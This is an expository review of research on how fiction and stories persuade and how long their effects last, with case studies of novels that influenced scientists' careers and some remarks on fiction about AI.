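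*Fact versus Fiction*, Krause-Galoni and Rucker's follow-up on advertisements, found that people thought more about the arguments in a story when they were grouped together. Grouping them didn't make the story less absorbing, and it made the story more persuasive when the arguments were strong. A scene in which one character lays out the whole case may therefore work better than hints in every chapter. The finding also means that readers can be absorbed in a story and still weigh an argument, which the simplest version of the busy-mind theory rules out.

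Stories may also meet less resistance because they are easier to follow. In *Narratives are Persuasive Because They are Easier to Understand* (2021), 554 students were randomly assigned to hear a recording about the risks of caffeine, either as a story or as plain information, or to hear no message. The researchers added white noise to some recordings to make listening harder. Students found the story easier to process, and greater ease was associated with greater persuasion. People tend to scrutinize information less when it feels easy to process. If that is why stories meet less resistance, a clearly written explainer should also meet less.

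### One story and three audiences

Xu and colleagues gave three groups of Americans the same two messages in favor of childcare policies, assigning people to the messages at random. One was a 671-word story about Alisha and Jason, working parents in Denver who struggle to find affordable childcare. The other was a 521-word argument for the same policies, without characters or a plot.

The table shows how the story compared with the plain argument, in standard deviations.

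| Sample | People analysed | Counterarguing | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online panel, roughly matched to the US population | 1,747 | 0.16 higher | 0.12 lower |
| State legislators | 297 | 0.32 higher | No clear difference |
| Volunteers from the website Prolific | 500 | No clear difference | 0.34 higher |

The story didn't reliably reduce counterarguing in any sample, and it increased counterarguing in two. Absorption rose only among the Prolific volunteers, who most resemble the people in earlier research. Most studies of stories have used students or online volunteers, so the averages in meta-analyses may not apply to other people.

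The effects on support were just as mixed. In the online panel, the story increased support for the policies among people who had opposed them at the start. This fits poorly with the theory that stories persuade by reducing objections, although the extra objections may have come from other people in the panel. Legislators who read the story were less willing to promote the policies than those who read the plain argument. The difference apparently came from Republicans who had opposed the policies beforehand.

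Xu and colleagues could only speculate about why the samples differed. Every state was debating at least one such policy at the time, so legislators had probably heard the arguments and may have had a party position to defend. More of the Prolific volunteers leaned towards the Democrats (76%, against 53% of the panel), and they took part in May 2020, when the pandemic had closed many childcare centres. The researchers also excluded everyone who spent less than 20 seconds on a message, which removed a third of the panel but only 5% of the Prolific sample.

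Reversals like this may be common. Daniel O'Keefe and Hans Hoeken reanalysed a meta-analysis of health messages and found that the average advantage of stories was a correlation of only .06. They calculated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −.11 to .24. An advocate whose story about AI persuades online volunteers can't assume that it will persuade lawmakers, or even that it won't hurt the advocate's case with them.

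### When the message is obvious

If stories lower people's resistance by hiding their aim to persuade, making that aim obvious should restore it. People often respond to pressure with reactance, an angry urge to protect their freedom to decide for themselves. *Message effects on psychological reactance*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found more reactance to language that threatened people's freedom than to gentler language (*r* = .20). That result is about wording in general, but a character who tells the audience what it must do uses the same kind of language.

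Stories made mainly to educate often end with an explicit appeal, such as an epilogue, because viewers might otherwise miss the point. *Reinforcement or Reactance* (2012) describes the risk that such an appeal also reveals the persuasive aim and provokes the resistance the story was supposed to avoid.

The story provoked more objections than the plain message did. Xu and colleagues mention perceived persuasive intent as a possible cause, but they didn't measure it. The story was obviously meant to persuade, since it included an explanation of how particular policies would help families like Alisha and Jason's. But the plain message advocated the same policies just as openly, so an obvious aim can't by itself explain the difference. Readers may resent advocacy more when it appears partway through a story than when it is open from the start.

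Scully and colleagues found a similar pattern in Australia. Adding a mother's personal story to a health advocate's arguments didn't reduce counterarguing. When they added both the story and a warning about the industry's tactics, counterarguing rose from 3.00 to 3.16 on a seven-point scale. This increase is small and may have occurred because listeners tired of the combined message, which was about twice as long as the arguments alone.

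On this reasoning, *The Terminator* should provoke less resistance than a drama that ends with a call to ban certain AI systems, because it contains no call to action and so gives viewers little to argue against. But viewers must then work out for themselves what, if anything, it implies about real AI.

### Hearing the other side later

The experiment by Scully and colleagues is also the most direct test of whether a story's effect survives an opposing argument. They randomly assigned 6,000 Australian adults to hear mock radio segments about a tax on sugary drinks or alcohol, or about a ban on sports sponsorship by the companies that make them. The control group heard only a short statement that obesity or alcohol was a serious problem. The other groups heard a health advocate's arguments, either alone or with additions. One addition was the mother's story about trying to protect her teenage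 daughter despite advertising and low prices.

About two weeks later, 3,285 of these people came back and heard an industry spokesperson argue against the policy. Support fell in every group, and the overall average was about a point lower on the seven-point scale than after the first message. The table shows how far each group remained above the control group after the rebuttal.

| What people heard first | Support above control group |
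|---|---|
| Arguments | 0.26 |
| Arguments and story | 0.32 |
| Arguments and warning about industry tactics | 0.31 |
| Arguments, warning and story | 0.28 |

People who had heard the story still supported the policy more than the control group did, by about 0.16 standard deviations. Support was nearly as high among people who had heard only the arguments, and the difference between these two groups could easily be due to chance. The story group also kept more negative beliefs about the industry than the control group, while the arguments-only group did not clearly do so. Scully and colleagues take this as a benefit of the story, but the story and arguments-only groups didn't differ reliably on these beliefs when compared directly.

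The study also had no group that came back without hearing the spokesperson's rebuttal, so nobody knows how much support each group would have had without it. The story may have protected people against the rebuttal, or its effect may have grown over the two weeks for other reasons. An earlier American experiment by Jeff Niederdeppe and colleagues, which used printed messages, did not find that stories gave such protection.

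Inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s, even gives a reason to expect beliefs from stories to be fragile. It holds that people defend a belief better if they have already met weak versions of the arguments against it. McGuire began with beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as that people should brush their teeth. If a film works by keeping objections out of mind, its viewers get no practice at answering them, so the man in the earlier example would be unprepared for the engineer's argument.

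Scully and colleagues' results don't show this weakness, since the story group resisted counterargument as well as the group that had heard the warning. But the story group had also heard roughly three minutes of argument, which may explain most of its resistance.

Putting a warning about misinformation into a story may make it less effective. *Comparing the efficacy of narrative and didactic inoculation in combating climate change* (2025) reports an experiment with 296 American adults on false claims about climate change. Some read a plain warning about fake experts, and others read a story about someone who either saw through them or fell for them. The plain warning made people feel more threatened by misinformation than either story did, the opposite of what the researchers expected. In inoculation theory, this feeling of threat motivates people to prepare a defence.

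## How long belief change from stories lasts

The effect of a persuasive message, such as a leaflet, usually fades in the weeks after people read it. Some psychologists think fiction is an exception, and that a novel or film can have a larger effect on beliefs after two weeks than it did at first. If so, most experiments on stories underestimate their effect, because they measure beliefs within minutes of the story ending. The claim comes mainly from a small German experiment reported in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007).

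### Two weeks after "The Kidnapping"

Of the experiment's 81 participants, 58 read "The Kidnapping", a 19-page story that Gerrig and Prentice had used before. A radical group takes a student captive, but it turns out that his parents and friends staged the kidnapping. The characters make 16 claims about the real world, eight true and eight false. Appel and Richter wrote two versions, so that each claim was true in one and false in the other. For example, in one version the characters claim that exercise strengthens the heart and lungs, and in the other that it weakens them. The other 23 participants read part of a novel that didn't mention these topics.

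Half of the participants rated the claims on a nine-point scale right after reading, and the other half did so two weeks later. The table shows the difference, in points, between ratings by readers of "The Kidnapping" and ratings by the comparison group.

| | Right after reading | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the truth when the story told the truth | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| Agreement with the truth when the story made a false claim | −0.34 | −0.61 |
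| Certainty when the story told the truth | +0.38 | +0.12 |
| Certainty when the story made a false claim | −0.21 | −0.05 |

The gap between the first two rows, which measures how much the story changed people's beliefs, grew from 0.34 to 0.76. If the story's effect had stayed constant, chance would produce growth this large about 3% of the time.

The effect of the false claims alone grew by 0.27 points, but the paper's standard errors imply that a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The rest of the growth came from true claims, which Appel and Richter had not expected to have any effect. Each participant answered only once, so the growth is a difference between two groups of 29 people, not a change measured in individual readers.

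Certainty matters because people are more likely to act on beliefs they feel sure of. Right after reading, people were less sure of their answers on topics where the story had misled them. Two weeks later, they were about as sure as the comparison group. Appel and Richter take this to mean that readers had merged the false claims with the rest of their knowledge. However, the change in certainty over the two weeks was not statistically significant (*p* = .32).

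### Remembering the claim and forgetting the source

A sleeper effect is a persuasive effect that is larger after a delay than straight after exposure. The psychologist Carl Hovland and two colleagues named it in 1949, after studying American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film. Nine weeks after the film, these soldiers' opinions differed more from those of soldiers who hadn't seen it than they had after five days. Hovland's group suggested that people forget where they heard something sooner than they forget what they heard. Later experiments showed that people could still name an untrustworthy source, so Hovland and Walter Weiss proposed instead that the claim starts to come to mind without its source.

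Appel and Richter apply this to fiction. Suppose a woman watches a film in which an AI system hides copies of itself on other computers. On the way home she dismisses the idea because it was only a film. Two weeks later she remembers the idea without thinking of the film, so she has no reason to dismiss the idea. Memory research partly supports this account. Marsh, Meade and Roediger found that readers could usually tell which information came from a story shortly after reading it, but were worse at this a week later.

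The sleeper effect itself is reliable only under narrow conditions, Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) conclude from the 17 experiments described in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*. One condition is that people learn the source is unreliable only after they have received the message. In the last experiment, agreement with the message rose by 0.30 standard deviations over six weeks when the disclaimer came after it, and fell by 0.08 when the disclaimer came before. Pratkanis and colleagues explain this by saying that people remember what they learn first for longer, so they forget a late disclaimer before they forget the message. Film audiences don't meet the condition of a late disclaimer, because they know before the film starts that it is fiction.

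*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 data sets, mostly on written arguments. Agreement with messages that people had reason to distrust rose over time by an average of 0.08 standard deviations. It rose by the same amount among people who received no message, so on average the message's effect neither grew nor faded. Agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by about 0.21. The effect of a distrusted message was more likely to grow when people learned the reason for distrust after the message and were able and motivated to think about the arguments.

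The theory also has a more basic problem when applied to fiction, because forgetting that a claim came from a film can strengthen a belief only if knowing this was weakening it. Green and Brock found that a fiction label had no reliable effect on beliefs, which suggests that forgetting the source would change little. Appel and Richter acknowledge that they did not test why the story's effect grew over time. They suggest that researchers could remind some people of the story just before asking about their beliefs. If forgetting the source causes the growth, the people who were reminded should not show it.

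### Attempts to find the effect with television

Since the German experiment, two experiments with television dramas have looked for growth over two weeks, and they disagree.

Jakob Jensen and colleagues showed 147 students an episode of the courtroom drama *Boston Legal* in which an EpiPen, an injector for severe allergic reactions, fails to save a child. Such a failure is very unlikely in reality. As Pacific Standard reported in *Misinformation in TV Drama Can Gain Credibility*, students who answered two weeks later were more likely to believe that EpiPens are ineffective than students who answered immediately. This is the closest match to the German result, but it concerns a single claim. Students who were more absorbed in the episode were no more likely to believe the claim, but those who identified with a character were.

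For *Our House of Cards?*, Morris and Evans (2014) had 87 American students watch the first episode of either *House of Cards*, about a ruthless congressman, or the comedy *The Office*. The table shows how strongly the students agreed with four statements, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement | *House of Cards*, at once | *House of Cards*, after two weeks | *The Office*, at once |
|---|---|---|---|
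| Effective politicians must be ruthless | 4.59 | 3.90 | 2.90 |
| Effective politicians must be manipulative | 4.68 | 3.47 | 2.75 |
| Effective politicians must spend a lot of time scheming | 4.26 | 3.53 | 2.90 |
| Politics is too complicated for me to understand | 4.29 | 5.07 | 3.38 |

Beliefs about politicians changed a lot at first, but about half of the change disappeared within two weeks. Morris and Evans describe this as a return to normal because the remaining differences from the comparison group were not statistically reliable. But that group had only 21 students, so the experiment was too small to distinguish a complete return from a partial one. The episode did not measurably affect whether students planned to vote or campaign.

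Agreement that politics is too complicated rose over the two weeks, as a sleeper effect would predict. But students gave the two-week answers between October 7 and 15, 2013, while a budget dispute had shut down much of the federal government. The shutdown alone could have made politics look more confusing. Students who watched *The Office* answered only in the first session, so there is no way to separate the effect of the program from the effect of the news.

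These experiments give some reason to think that fiction's effects can last two weeks, since none of the beliefs measured returned fully to the comparison group's average. The experiments don't establish that fiction generally becomes more persuasive with time. How much of the effect remains probably depends on the belief. People rarely hear about EpiPens, for instance, but they hear about politicians every day, and the news may have replaced what they took from *House of Cards*. AI is now in the news constantly, so beliefs about it may be more like beliefs about politicians.

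### A lasting advantage is not a growing effect

The best evidence over longer periods comes from a meta-analysis by Oschatz and Marker, which pooled 14 experiments that compared a single story with a single non-story message and followed people for 1 to 180 days, 62 on average. The table shows how much more persuasive the stories were, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | At once | At follow-up | Margin of error at follow-up |
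|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.06 to 0.26 |
| Beliefs | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.11 to 0.34 |
| Attitudes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Intentions | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.23 |
| Behavior | Not measured | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.28 |

In the first row, the difference between two messages lasted for months, but it could have done so even if the effects of both wore off. Suppose a story shifts attitudes by 0.40 at first and a leaflet shifts them by 0.26, a difference of 0.14. Two months later, the story's effect has fallen to 0.20 and the leaflet's to 0.04. The difference is now 0.16, although the story has lost half of its effect. The same differences would also fit two effects that had both grown. To measure how the story's own effect changed, researchers need a group that received no message and answered the same questions on both dates.

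Oschatz and Marker considered whether a story's effect fades at the same rate as a plain message's, or at a different one. It might fade faster because absorbed readers think less about the arguments, or more slowly because people keep thinking about a good story for days. They favor the same rate, since stories' advantage over plain messages at follow-up was statistically indistinguishable from their advantage at the start.

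The paper also reports that the advantage shrank by about 0.002 standard deviations per day across the experiments, which makes it look less durable. The paper describes this decline as close to zero, but over 80 days it adds up to 0.16, the whole average advantage. Experiments with long follow-ups may differ from the others in other ways, so this doesn't show that the advantage disappears in under three months. It does make the average weak evidence of how people differ six months after a story.

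The results are also hard to apply to fiction about AI. All but two of the experiments were about health. In the seven that used fiction, the advantage at follow-up was 0.08, but this is uncertain because the margin of error just includes zero. The figure for true stories was 0.11, so fiction may not do much worse. Absorption helped to explain the advantage of stories at first but not at follow-up, so these experiments give little sign that it keeps a story's influence going.

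The 14 experiments include Appel and Richter's, although its comparison group read part of a novel rather than a plain message. The two papers don't contradict each other, because Appel and Richter compared a story containing false claims with a story without them, while Oschatz and Marker mostly measured what the story form adds to a message.

### When readers learn that a story was false

A belief gained from a story could also end early if readers found out that the story was untrue. Melanie Green, one of the two psychologists who developed transportation theory, tested this with John Donahue in a 2011 experiment with 160 people. Some read a story about drug addiction knowing it was fiction, and others read it believing it was factual. Afterward, some of the second group learned that the story contained accidental errors, and others learned that the author had deliberately deceived them.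 A comparison group did not read the story.

According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, readers thought much less of the author who had lied but didn't change their view of the characters. They also kept the beliefs they had taken from the story. In every version, their attitudes differed from those of people who hadn't read the story, even when they had just heard that it was false. When Green and Donahue asked readers to circle false notes in the text, the results suggested that readers were trying to correct for the errors but couldn't do it well.

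This also counts against the theory that beliefs grow as people forget the source, because these readers believed the story's message before they had time to forget that the story was false.

The experiment had only about 30 people in each group, so the correction could have removed a good part of the story's effect without the experiment detecting it. Participants also weren't necessarily wrong to keep the beliefs. One belief was that people in a neighborhood can influence someone to take hard drugs, which may well be true even if the author invented every character. Similarly, someone who learns that a film's rogue computer is technically absurd has a reason to doubt the film, but hasn't learned whether real AI systems could escape control.

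A more specific correction, such as one that identifies the false claim and gives the correct fact, might work better, though it may need repeating. Research on misinformation outside fiction shows that people usually accept a correction at first, but their belief in the false claim partly returns over time. Preparing readers beforehand doesn't reliably help. In some experiments, people recalled the correct fact before reading the story but still relied on its errors afterwards.

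### One story and decades of stories

All of these experiments gave people one story, while an adult today may have watched films about dangerous machines since childhood. The effect of many stories depends on how much of each one survives until the next. If every film shifts a belief by *s* standard deviations, and a share *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next film, the shift just after a film eventually settles at

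total shift = *s* + *rs* + *r*²*s* + … = *s* / (1 − *r*)

Rahmani and colleagues found an average shift of *s* = 0.24 for stories made to entertain. If each film shifts beliefs by that much and half of the shift survives until the next film, the total settles at 0.48. If almost nothing survives, because the films are a year apart and the effect fades within weeks, the total never rises much above 0.24. If 90% survives, it reaches 2.4, which is too large to be plausible. The calculation assumes that every film adds as much as the first, but the tenth probably adds less because most of its audience already know the plot in which the machine turns on its makers. Some films also show friendly machines, which could push beliefs the other way.

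Repetition could still matter even if later films add nothing new, because each film may refresh a fading belief. People tend to rate a statement as more likely to be true when they have heard it before. When Marsh, Meade and Roediger had people read the same stories more than once, rereading did not help them avoid the errors.

Most evidence on long exposure comes from surveys that compare heavy and light viewers, which can't rule out selection effects. Studies of serial dramas that promote health or literacy come closer to showing what long exposure does, because the dramas run for months. Appel and Richter cite evidence of large and lasting effects from such programs, but most of it comes from comparisons without random assignment.

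A better design would randomly assign people to watch one, four or twelve films about AI over a year, while a comparison group watched similar films that weren't about AI. Researchers would question all the groups on the same dates, including a year after the last film, so that any news story about AI would affect the groups equally. They could question some people only at the end, in case repeated questioning changes people's beliefs. Reminding half of the viewers about the films before the last questionnaire would test whether forgetting the source of an idea affects belief in it.

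Such an experiment would have to be large. It would need about 16/*d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d*. For the average effect of 0.11 that Rahmani and colleagues found in field experiments, it would need about 1,300 people in each group who stay to the end. Appel and Richter had 29 readers at each date.

A cheaper option is to use a natural experiment, such as a series that reaches some countries a year before others. Pollsters could ask people in both groups of countries about AI before and after the first release. This would include people watching a whole season at home, but news about AI might differ between the countries during that year, and many people in the later countries might find a way to watch early.

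## How fiction has steered careers in science

Careers last far longer than any of these experiments did, so the evidence on them comes from letters, memoirs and surveys. AI alignment is too young to have much of this evidence, but older fields have plenty, including accounts from several famous scientists who credited a novel with influencing their careers.

### Leo Szilard and *The World Set Free*

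In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a way to release the energy in atoms, then tried to keep it secret because it might lead to bombs. People who worry about AI have taken an interest in him because he tried to prepare for a dangerous technology before it existed. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Katja Grace questioned a historian of nuclear secrecy about Szilard's patent. The interview was part of a study by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, of early efforts to avert predicted problems.

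In Berlin in 1932, Szilard read *The World Set Free*, a novel H. G. Wells had written in 1913. In the novel, scientists discover artificial radioactivity in 1933, and industry later runs on atomic energy. In a world war in 1956, atomic bombs destroy the major cities, and the survivors set up a world government. Szilard could have got the physics, the ambition to work on atomic energy, or the fear that made him want secrecy from the novel, and the evidence is different for each.

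The novel can't have given Szilard the physics, because his idea depended on neutrons, which James Chadwick discovered in 1932. If a neutron split an atom and released two more neutrons, these could split two more atoms, and so on in a chain reaction. Szilard recalled in *Reminiscences* (1968), which his widow edited from tapes, that he thought of this while crossing a London street in September 1933. He had just read in a newspaper that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called talk of industrial atomic energy "moonshine". He said the novel had impressed him, but "I didn't regard it as anything but fiction", and it hadn't made him wonder whether such things could happen.

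The evidence that fiction inspired ambition is stronger. Szilard was tempted to move into biology in 1933, and he cited the novel when explaining why he didn't. But he also described a 1932 conversation with Otto Mandl, who had acquired the German rights to Wells's books. Mandl thought humanity could escape its endless wars only through a heroic project to leave the earth. Szilard replied that if he came to agree, he would probably go into nuclear physics, because only atomic energy could take people that far. When researchers in Paris produced artificial radioactivity soon afterwards, he had a tool for exploring his idea and found physics too exciting to leave.

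Szilard's wish to save the world was also older than his reading of the novel. *Chapter 1 Moonshine*, an extract from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb published on the website of the bookseller Powell's, calls this wish Szilard's deepest ambition. It adds that Szilard read *The Open Conspiracy*, a political tract by Wells, in 1928. Wells may therefore have influenced Szilard's ambition through political argument four years before he influenced it through fiction.

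Szilard credited the novel most clearly when he explained why he wanted one of his patents kept secret. He applied for it in the spring of 1934, and it described the laws of a chain reaction. He didn't want it published because he knew what it would mean, "and I knew it because I had read H. G. Wells". A British patent could stay secret only if the government owned it, so he assigned his to the Admiralty, which ran the navy. The government sealed the patent in 1936 and published it in 1949.

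However, Szilard recorded this explanation around 1960, a quarter of a century later and after Hiroshima. In a letter of 1957, he had explained the secrecy without mentioning Wells. He wrote that he had been convinced a chain reaction could set off violent explosions. A physicist could reach that conclusion from the arithmetic alone. If every split atom leads to two more, the number doubles each round, and after 80 rounds it is

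2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

which is about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

An earlier letter shows that Szilard had the novel in mind while he was filing patents. On March 17, 1934, five days after his first application, he sent a few pages of the book to Sir Hugo Hirst, the head of Britain's General Electric Company (1934). He joked that it was all moonshine, but added that the writers might forecast the industrial uses of the new physics more accurately than the scientists. He called the other parts of the book "rather boring" but recommended three paragraphs about a new source of energy.

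Those other parts include the atomic war, which Szilard described around 1960 as exceedingly vivid and realistic. His opinion of the book may have risen after later events made it look prophetic. But when he wrote the letter, he was also hoping to interest Hirst's company in his inventions, so he had good reason not to dwell on bombs. The letter is strong evidence that the novel encouraged him to think about atomic energy, but it neither supports nor refutes his later account of the fear.

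Retellings can make the link look stronger than it was. Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, quotes Rhodes's version of the street crossing, in which Szilard immediately thinks of building atomic bombs. In the corresponding passage of *Reminiscences*, Szilard thinks only of a chain reaction. Wellerstein also notes that details of the scene are disputed.

By December 1938, Szilard had given up on the chain reaction and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later, he learned that German chemists had split uranium, and everything Wells had predicted "appeared suddenly real" to him. He asked physicists in America and France not to publish related results, in case they helped Germany. Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility and that caution meant playing it down, while Szilard thought caution meant assuming it would work. Edward Teller agreed with Szilard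 about secrecy, but the effort failed after a French team published its results.

Nothing in Szilard's account suggests that Teller needed a novel to reach this view. Szilard himself tended to act early on signs of danger. In 1930 he moved all his money out of Germany after a banker made an alarming speech about war reparations, and in 1933 he kept two packed suitcases in his room and left within weeks of Hitler taking office. So he would probably have seen the danger of a chain reaction without reading Wells, though Wells may have helped him see it sooner, when other physicists took little interest in the idea.

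### Three rocket pioneers

Robert Goddard, who launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, was fifteen when he read a newspaper version of Wells's *The War of the Worlds*. The *Boston Post* ran it in early 1898 and moved the Martian invasion to the area around Boston, where he lived. According to American Heritage, Goddard said that this story and the paper's next serial "gripped my imagination tremendously". Air & Space's *The Misunderstood Professor* identifies the second serial as *Edison's Conquest of Mars* by Garrett Serviss.

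In the autumn of 1899, Goddard climbed a cherry tree to prune it and imagined building a device that could reach Mars, and he spent the rest of his life working on rockets. Invention & Technology's *The Rocket Man* quotes his 1927 autobiographical sketch: "I was a different boy when I descended the tree".

He imagined going to Mars, so the serials probably influenced what he pictured in the tree. The case that they made him an engineer is weaker. He had blown up his chemistry set as a boy, and he read *Scientific American* and a popular encyclopedia that taught him Newton's laws. Clark University's *From Dream* counts Wells among his seminal influences, but also describes how illness kept him at home for much of his childhood, reading a great deal. He climbed the cherry tree more than a year after the serials and wrote the sketch 28 years after that.

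Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in Russia and Hermann Oberth in Transylvania worked out the theory of space rockets independently, and both credited Jules Verne. Tsiolkovsky wrote that Verne had probably planted the idea, though he couldn't remember exactly what had first led him to make calculations. Oberth recalled reading *From the Earth to the Moon* at about eleven and rereading it until he nearly knew it by heart.

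Verne did not give either of them a workable design. His travellers leave the earth in a shell fired from a cannon about 274 meters long, at roughly 11,000 meters per second. If the shell speeds up evenly along the barrel, its acceleration is

*a* = *v*² / 2*L* = 11,000² / (2 × 274) ≈ 220,000 m/s²

or more than 20,000 times the acceleration of a falling object, which would crush the passengers at once. Oberth recognized this problem and looked for a gentler launch. The novel gave him a goal and a mistake to correct, and he could work on both for years.

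Three men in three countries had the idea of space rockets independently, so the rockets would almost certainly have come without any one of them. They might not have come as soon without the novels, which could have prompted all three men. But Verne and Wells were among the most popular authors of their time, so a bright boy interested in machines would probably have read at least one of them whether or not he went on to build rockets.

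The German army funded the largest early rocket program because it wanted weapons, and fiction had little to do with that decision. In 1932 the army recruited the young Wernher von Braun from an amateur space travel society.

### Joseph Engelberger and Asimov's robots

Joseph Engelberger, who started the first company to make industrial robots, credited Isaac Asimov's stories with inspiring him. Asimov was tired of plots in which robots destroy their makers, so from 1939 he wrote about robots that engineers had designed to be safe, with built-in laws against harming people.

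Accounts differ on what Engelberger read and when. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, quotes a claim that Engelberger read *I, Robot* as a teenager. But the book came out in 1950, when Engelberger, born in July 1925, was about 25. He could have read the individual stories in magazines, which would fit a 1982 *New York Times* profile that dates his interest to about four decades earlier, when he was a physics student at Columbia University (reposted by Afflictor in *Isaac Is More Than Just A Whimsical Tribute To Mr. Asimov*, 2016).

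George Devol, not Engelberger, invented the robot arm. Smithsonian dates Devol's patent filing to 1954, two years before the two men met. Devol came to the idea through engineering. He worked with light sensors, used them to make automatic doors, and in the 1940s designed a "teachable machine" that followed magnetically stored commands. He told a magazine, quoted in Tedium (2018), that the next step was to put a hand on the machine and move parts around.

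Devol and Engelberger met at a cocktail party, where they bonded over science fiction. Engelberger recalled in Electronic Design that he replied, "Gee, that sounds like a robot", when Devol described his invention. Engelberger persuaded his employer to license the patent, then raised money to buy the license and the company's aerospace division. The new company, Unimation, had a robot arm working in a General Motors factory by 1961.

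If Asimov made a difference, it was probably in Engelberger's willingness to hear Devol out. Devol had tried to interest many companies and said of Engelberger, "He was the one that listened." According to Engelberger, Devol scared off most businessmen by describing his whole dream at once. Engelberger, who had spent his youth reading about useful robots, may have found the dream less alarming. But he was also designing control systems for jet engines and nuclear plants, so he had the training to see that Devol's machine could work.

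The credit became public long after the event. Asimov wrote the foreword to Engelberger's book *Robotics in Practice* (1980), 24 years after the cocktail party. In 1982, Unimation was developing a robot called Isaac to serve coffee in its boardroom. By then the story was good publicity, though that doesn't make it false. At 84, Engelberger told Westfair Online that Asimov had speculated that robots were possible, "and I said, 'Why don't I go ahead and build it?'" This version leaves out Devol. The 2015 *New York Times* obituary *Joseph F. Engelberger, a Leader of the Robot Revolution, Dies at 90*, reprinted by an automation trade association, covers Devol's concepts but doesn't mention Asimov.

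### Dana Scully and women in science

Dana Scully is a doctor and FBI agent in *The X-Files*, a television series that ran from 1993 to 2002 and returned in 2016. For two decades, commentators speculated about a "Scully effect", in which the character had drawn women into science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). In February 2018, the Geena Davis Institute, which studies gender in media, worked with 21st Century Fox, whose network had broadcast the series, and the advertising firm J. Walter Thompson to survey 2,021 American women aged 25 or older.

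In the survey for the Geena Davis Institute's *The "Scully Effect"* (2018), half of the women who knew Dana Scully from *The X-Files* said the character had increased their interest in STEM. Of those who worked in STEM, 63% said she had been a role model.

| | Eight or more episodes | Fewer or none |
|---|---|---|
| Considered working in STEM | 40% | 28% |
| Studied STEM | 28% | 22% |
| Worked in STEM | 24% | 16% |
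| Strongly agreed they would choose STEM if they could start again | 27% | 17% |

The institute concluded that these results confirm the Scully effect. They do show that regular viewers were 1.5 times as likely to have worked in STEM (24/16), but girls who already liked science may also have been more likely to watch a series about a scientist. Suppose 30% of girls who like science go on to work in STEM, compared with 10% of other girls, and the series has no effect on anyone. If 70% of regular viewers liked science as girls, and 30% of the other women did, the two groups' rates are

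0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% = 24%

0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 16%

These figures match the survey's exactly. The 70% and 30% are invented, and the true gap in early interest may have been smaller. But the survey didn't measure what the women liked before they watched, so it can't rule this explanation out.

The women's ages are another problem. In the sample, 71% were at least 40, so they were about 15 or older when the series began, and those over 47 were already past the usual age for finishing college. The survey also counted viewers of the new episodes, so a woman who became an engineer in 1990 and first watched the show in 2016 would count as a regular viewer who worked in STEM. She might sincerely call Scully a role model, because a character can encourage someone in a career she has already chosen.

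The respondents were volunteers, and the institute deliberately included extra viewers and extra women in STEM, then weighted the results to correct for this. It also reported differences as significant at the 0.10 level, which is more lenient than the usual 0.05. The gap in STEM work is probably real, but the survey doesn't show how much of it the series caused.

### How many people a field owes to a story

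How much a story mattered to a field depends on both how strongly it affected people's career choices and how many of the field's members had come across it, so a proven effect on careers isn't enough to show that it mattered much. Suppose 1,000 people enter a field, 900 of them have read a certain novel, and reading it made a person 1.1 times as likely to enter. Without the novel, 900/1.1, or about 818, of those readers would still have entered, so the novel accounts for the other 82, about 8% of the field's members. If the novel had doubled a reader's chance of entering, only 450 of the readers would have entered without it, and it would account for the other 450, or 45% of the members.

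In general, if a share *p* of a field's members had met the story, and the story multiplied the chance of entry by *R*, then

share owed to the story = *p*(*R* − 1) / *R*

| *p* | *R* | Calculation | Share owed to the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 × 0.1 / 1.1 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 × 1 / 2 | 45% |

The chance that the novel caused a given reader in the field to join is (*R* − 1)/*R*, assuming that it discouraged nobody. With *R* = 1.1, this is only about 9%, so ten of every eleven readers in the field would have joined anyway. Many of them may sincerely remember the novel as what drew them in.

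The survey of *X-Files* viewers shows how much the answer depends on *p* as well. Regular viewers made up 39% of the sample, and at the rates in the table they would account for about 49% of the women who had worked in STEM. If the series caused the whole difference between 24% and 16%, it would be responsible for

0.49 × (1.5 − 1) / 1.5 ≈ 16%

of them. But the sample included extra viewers, and the institute put the share of American women who watch the series at about 3%. In that case, viewers would be only 4.4% of women who had worked in STEM, and the share owed to the series would be 1.5%. That is probably too low, because some women who watched in the 1990s had stopped by 2018. Neither figure allows for earlier interest in science, which would reduce both.

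The formula counts people, so it fits large fields better than it fits Szilard, who was important because he was early. It also assumes that nobody else would have taken the places of the people fiction drew in. If a university has ten places in astronomy each year and a novel brings in two of the ten students, two other applicants would probably have taken those places without the novel, and the number of astronomers would have been the same.

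### Why surveys of scientists can't supply *R*

A survey of people in a field can measure *p*, but *R* is a comparison with people who never read the story, and it requires knowing how many of each group did not enter. If *e* is the share of all potential entrants who met the story, then

*R* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*e* / (1 − *e*)]

Suppose again that 90% of a field's members have read a novel. The table shows what this would mean for different values of *e*.

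| Potential entrants who read it (*e*) | *R* | Share of the field owed to it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0% |
| 89% | 1.1 | 8% |
| 82% | 2 | 45% |
| 64% | 5 | 72% |

The novel would account for none of the field's members if 90% of potential entrants had read it, but for nearly half if 82% had. A survey of members can't distinguish these cases, however many people answer, because it doesn't measure how many potential entrants had read the novel. It can only set an upper limit, since the share of members drawn in by a story can't exceed the share who had encountered it. The number of alignment researchers who have read HPMOR is hard to interpret without the same information about potential entrants.

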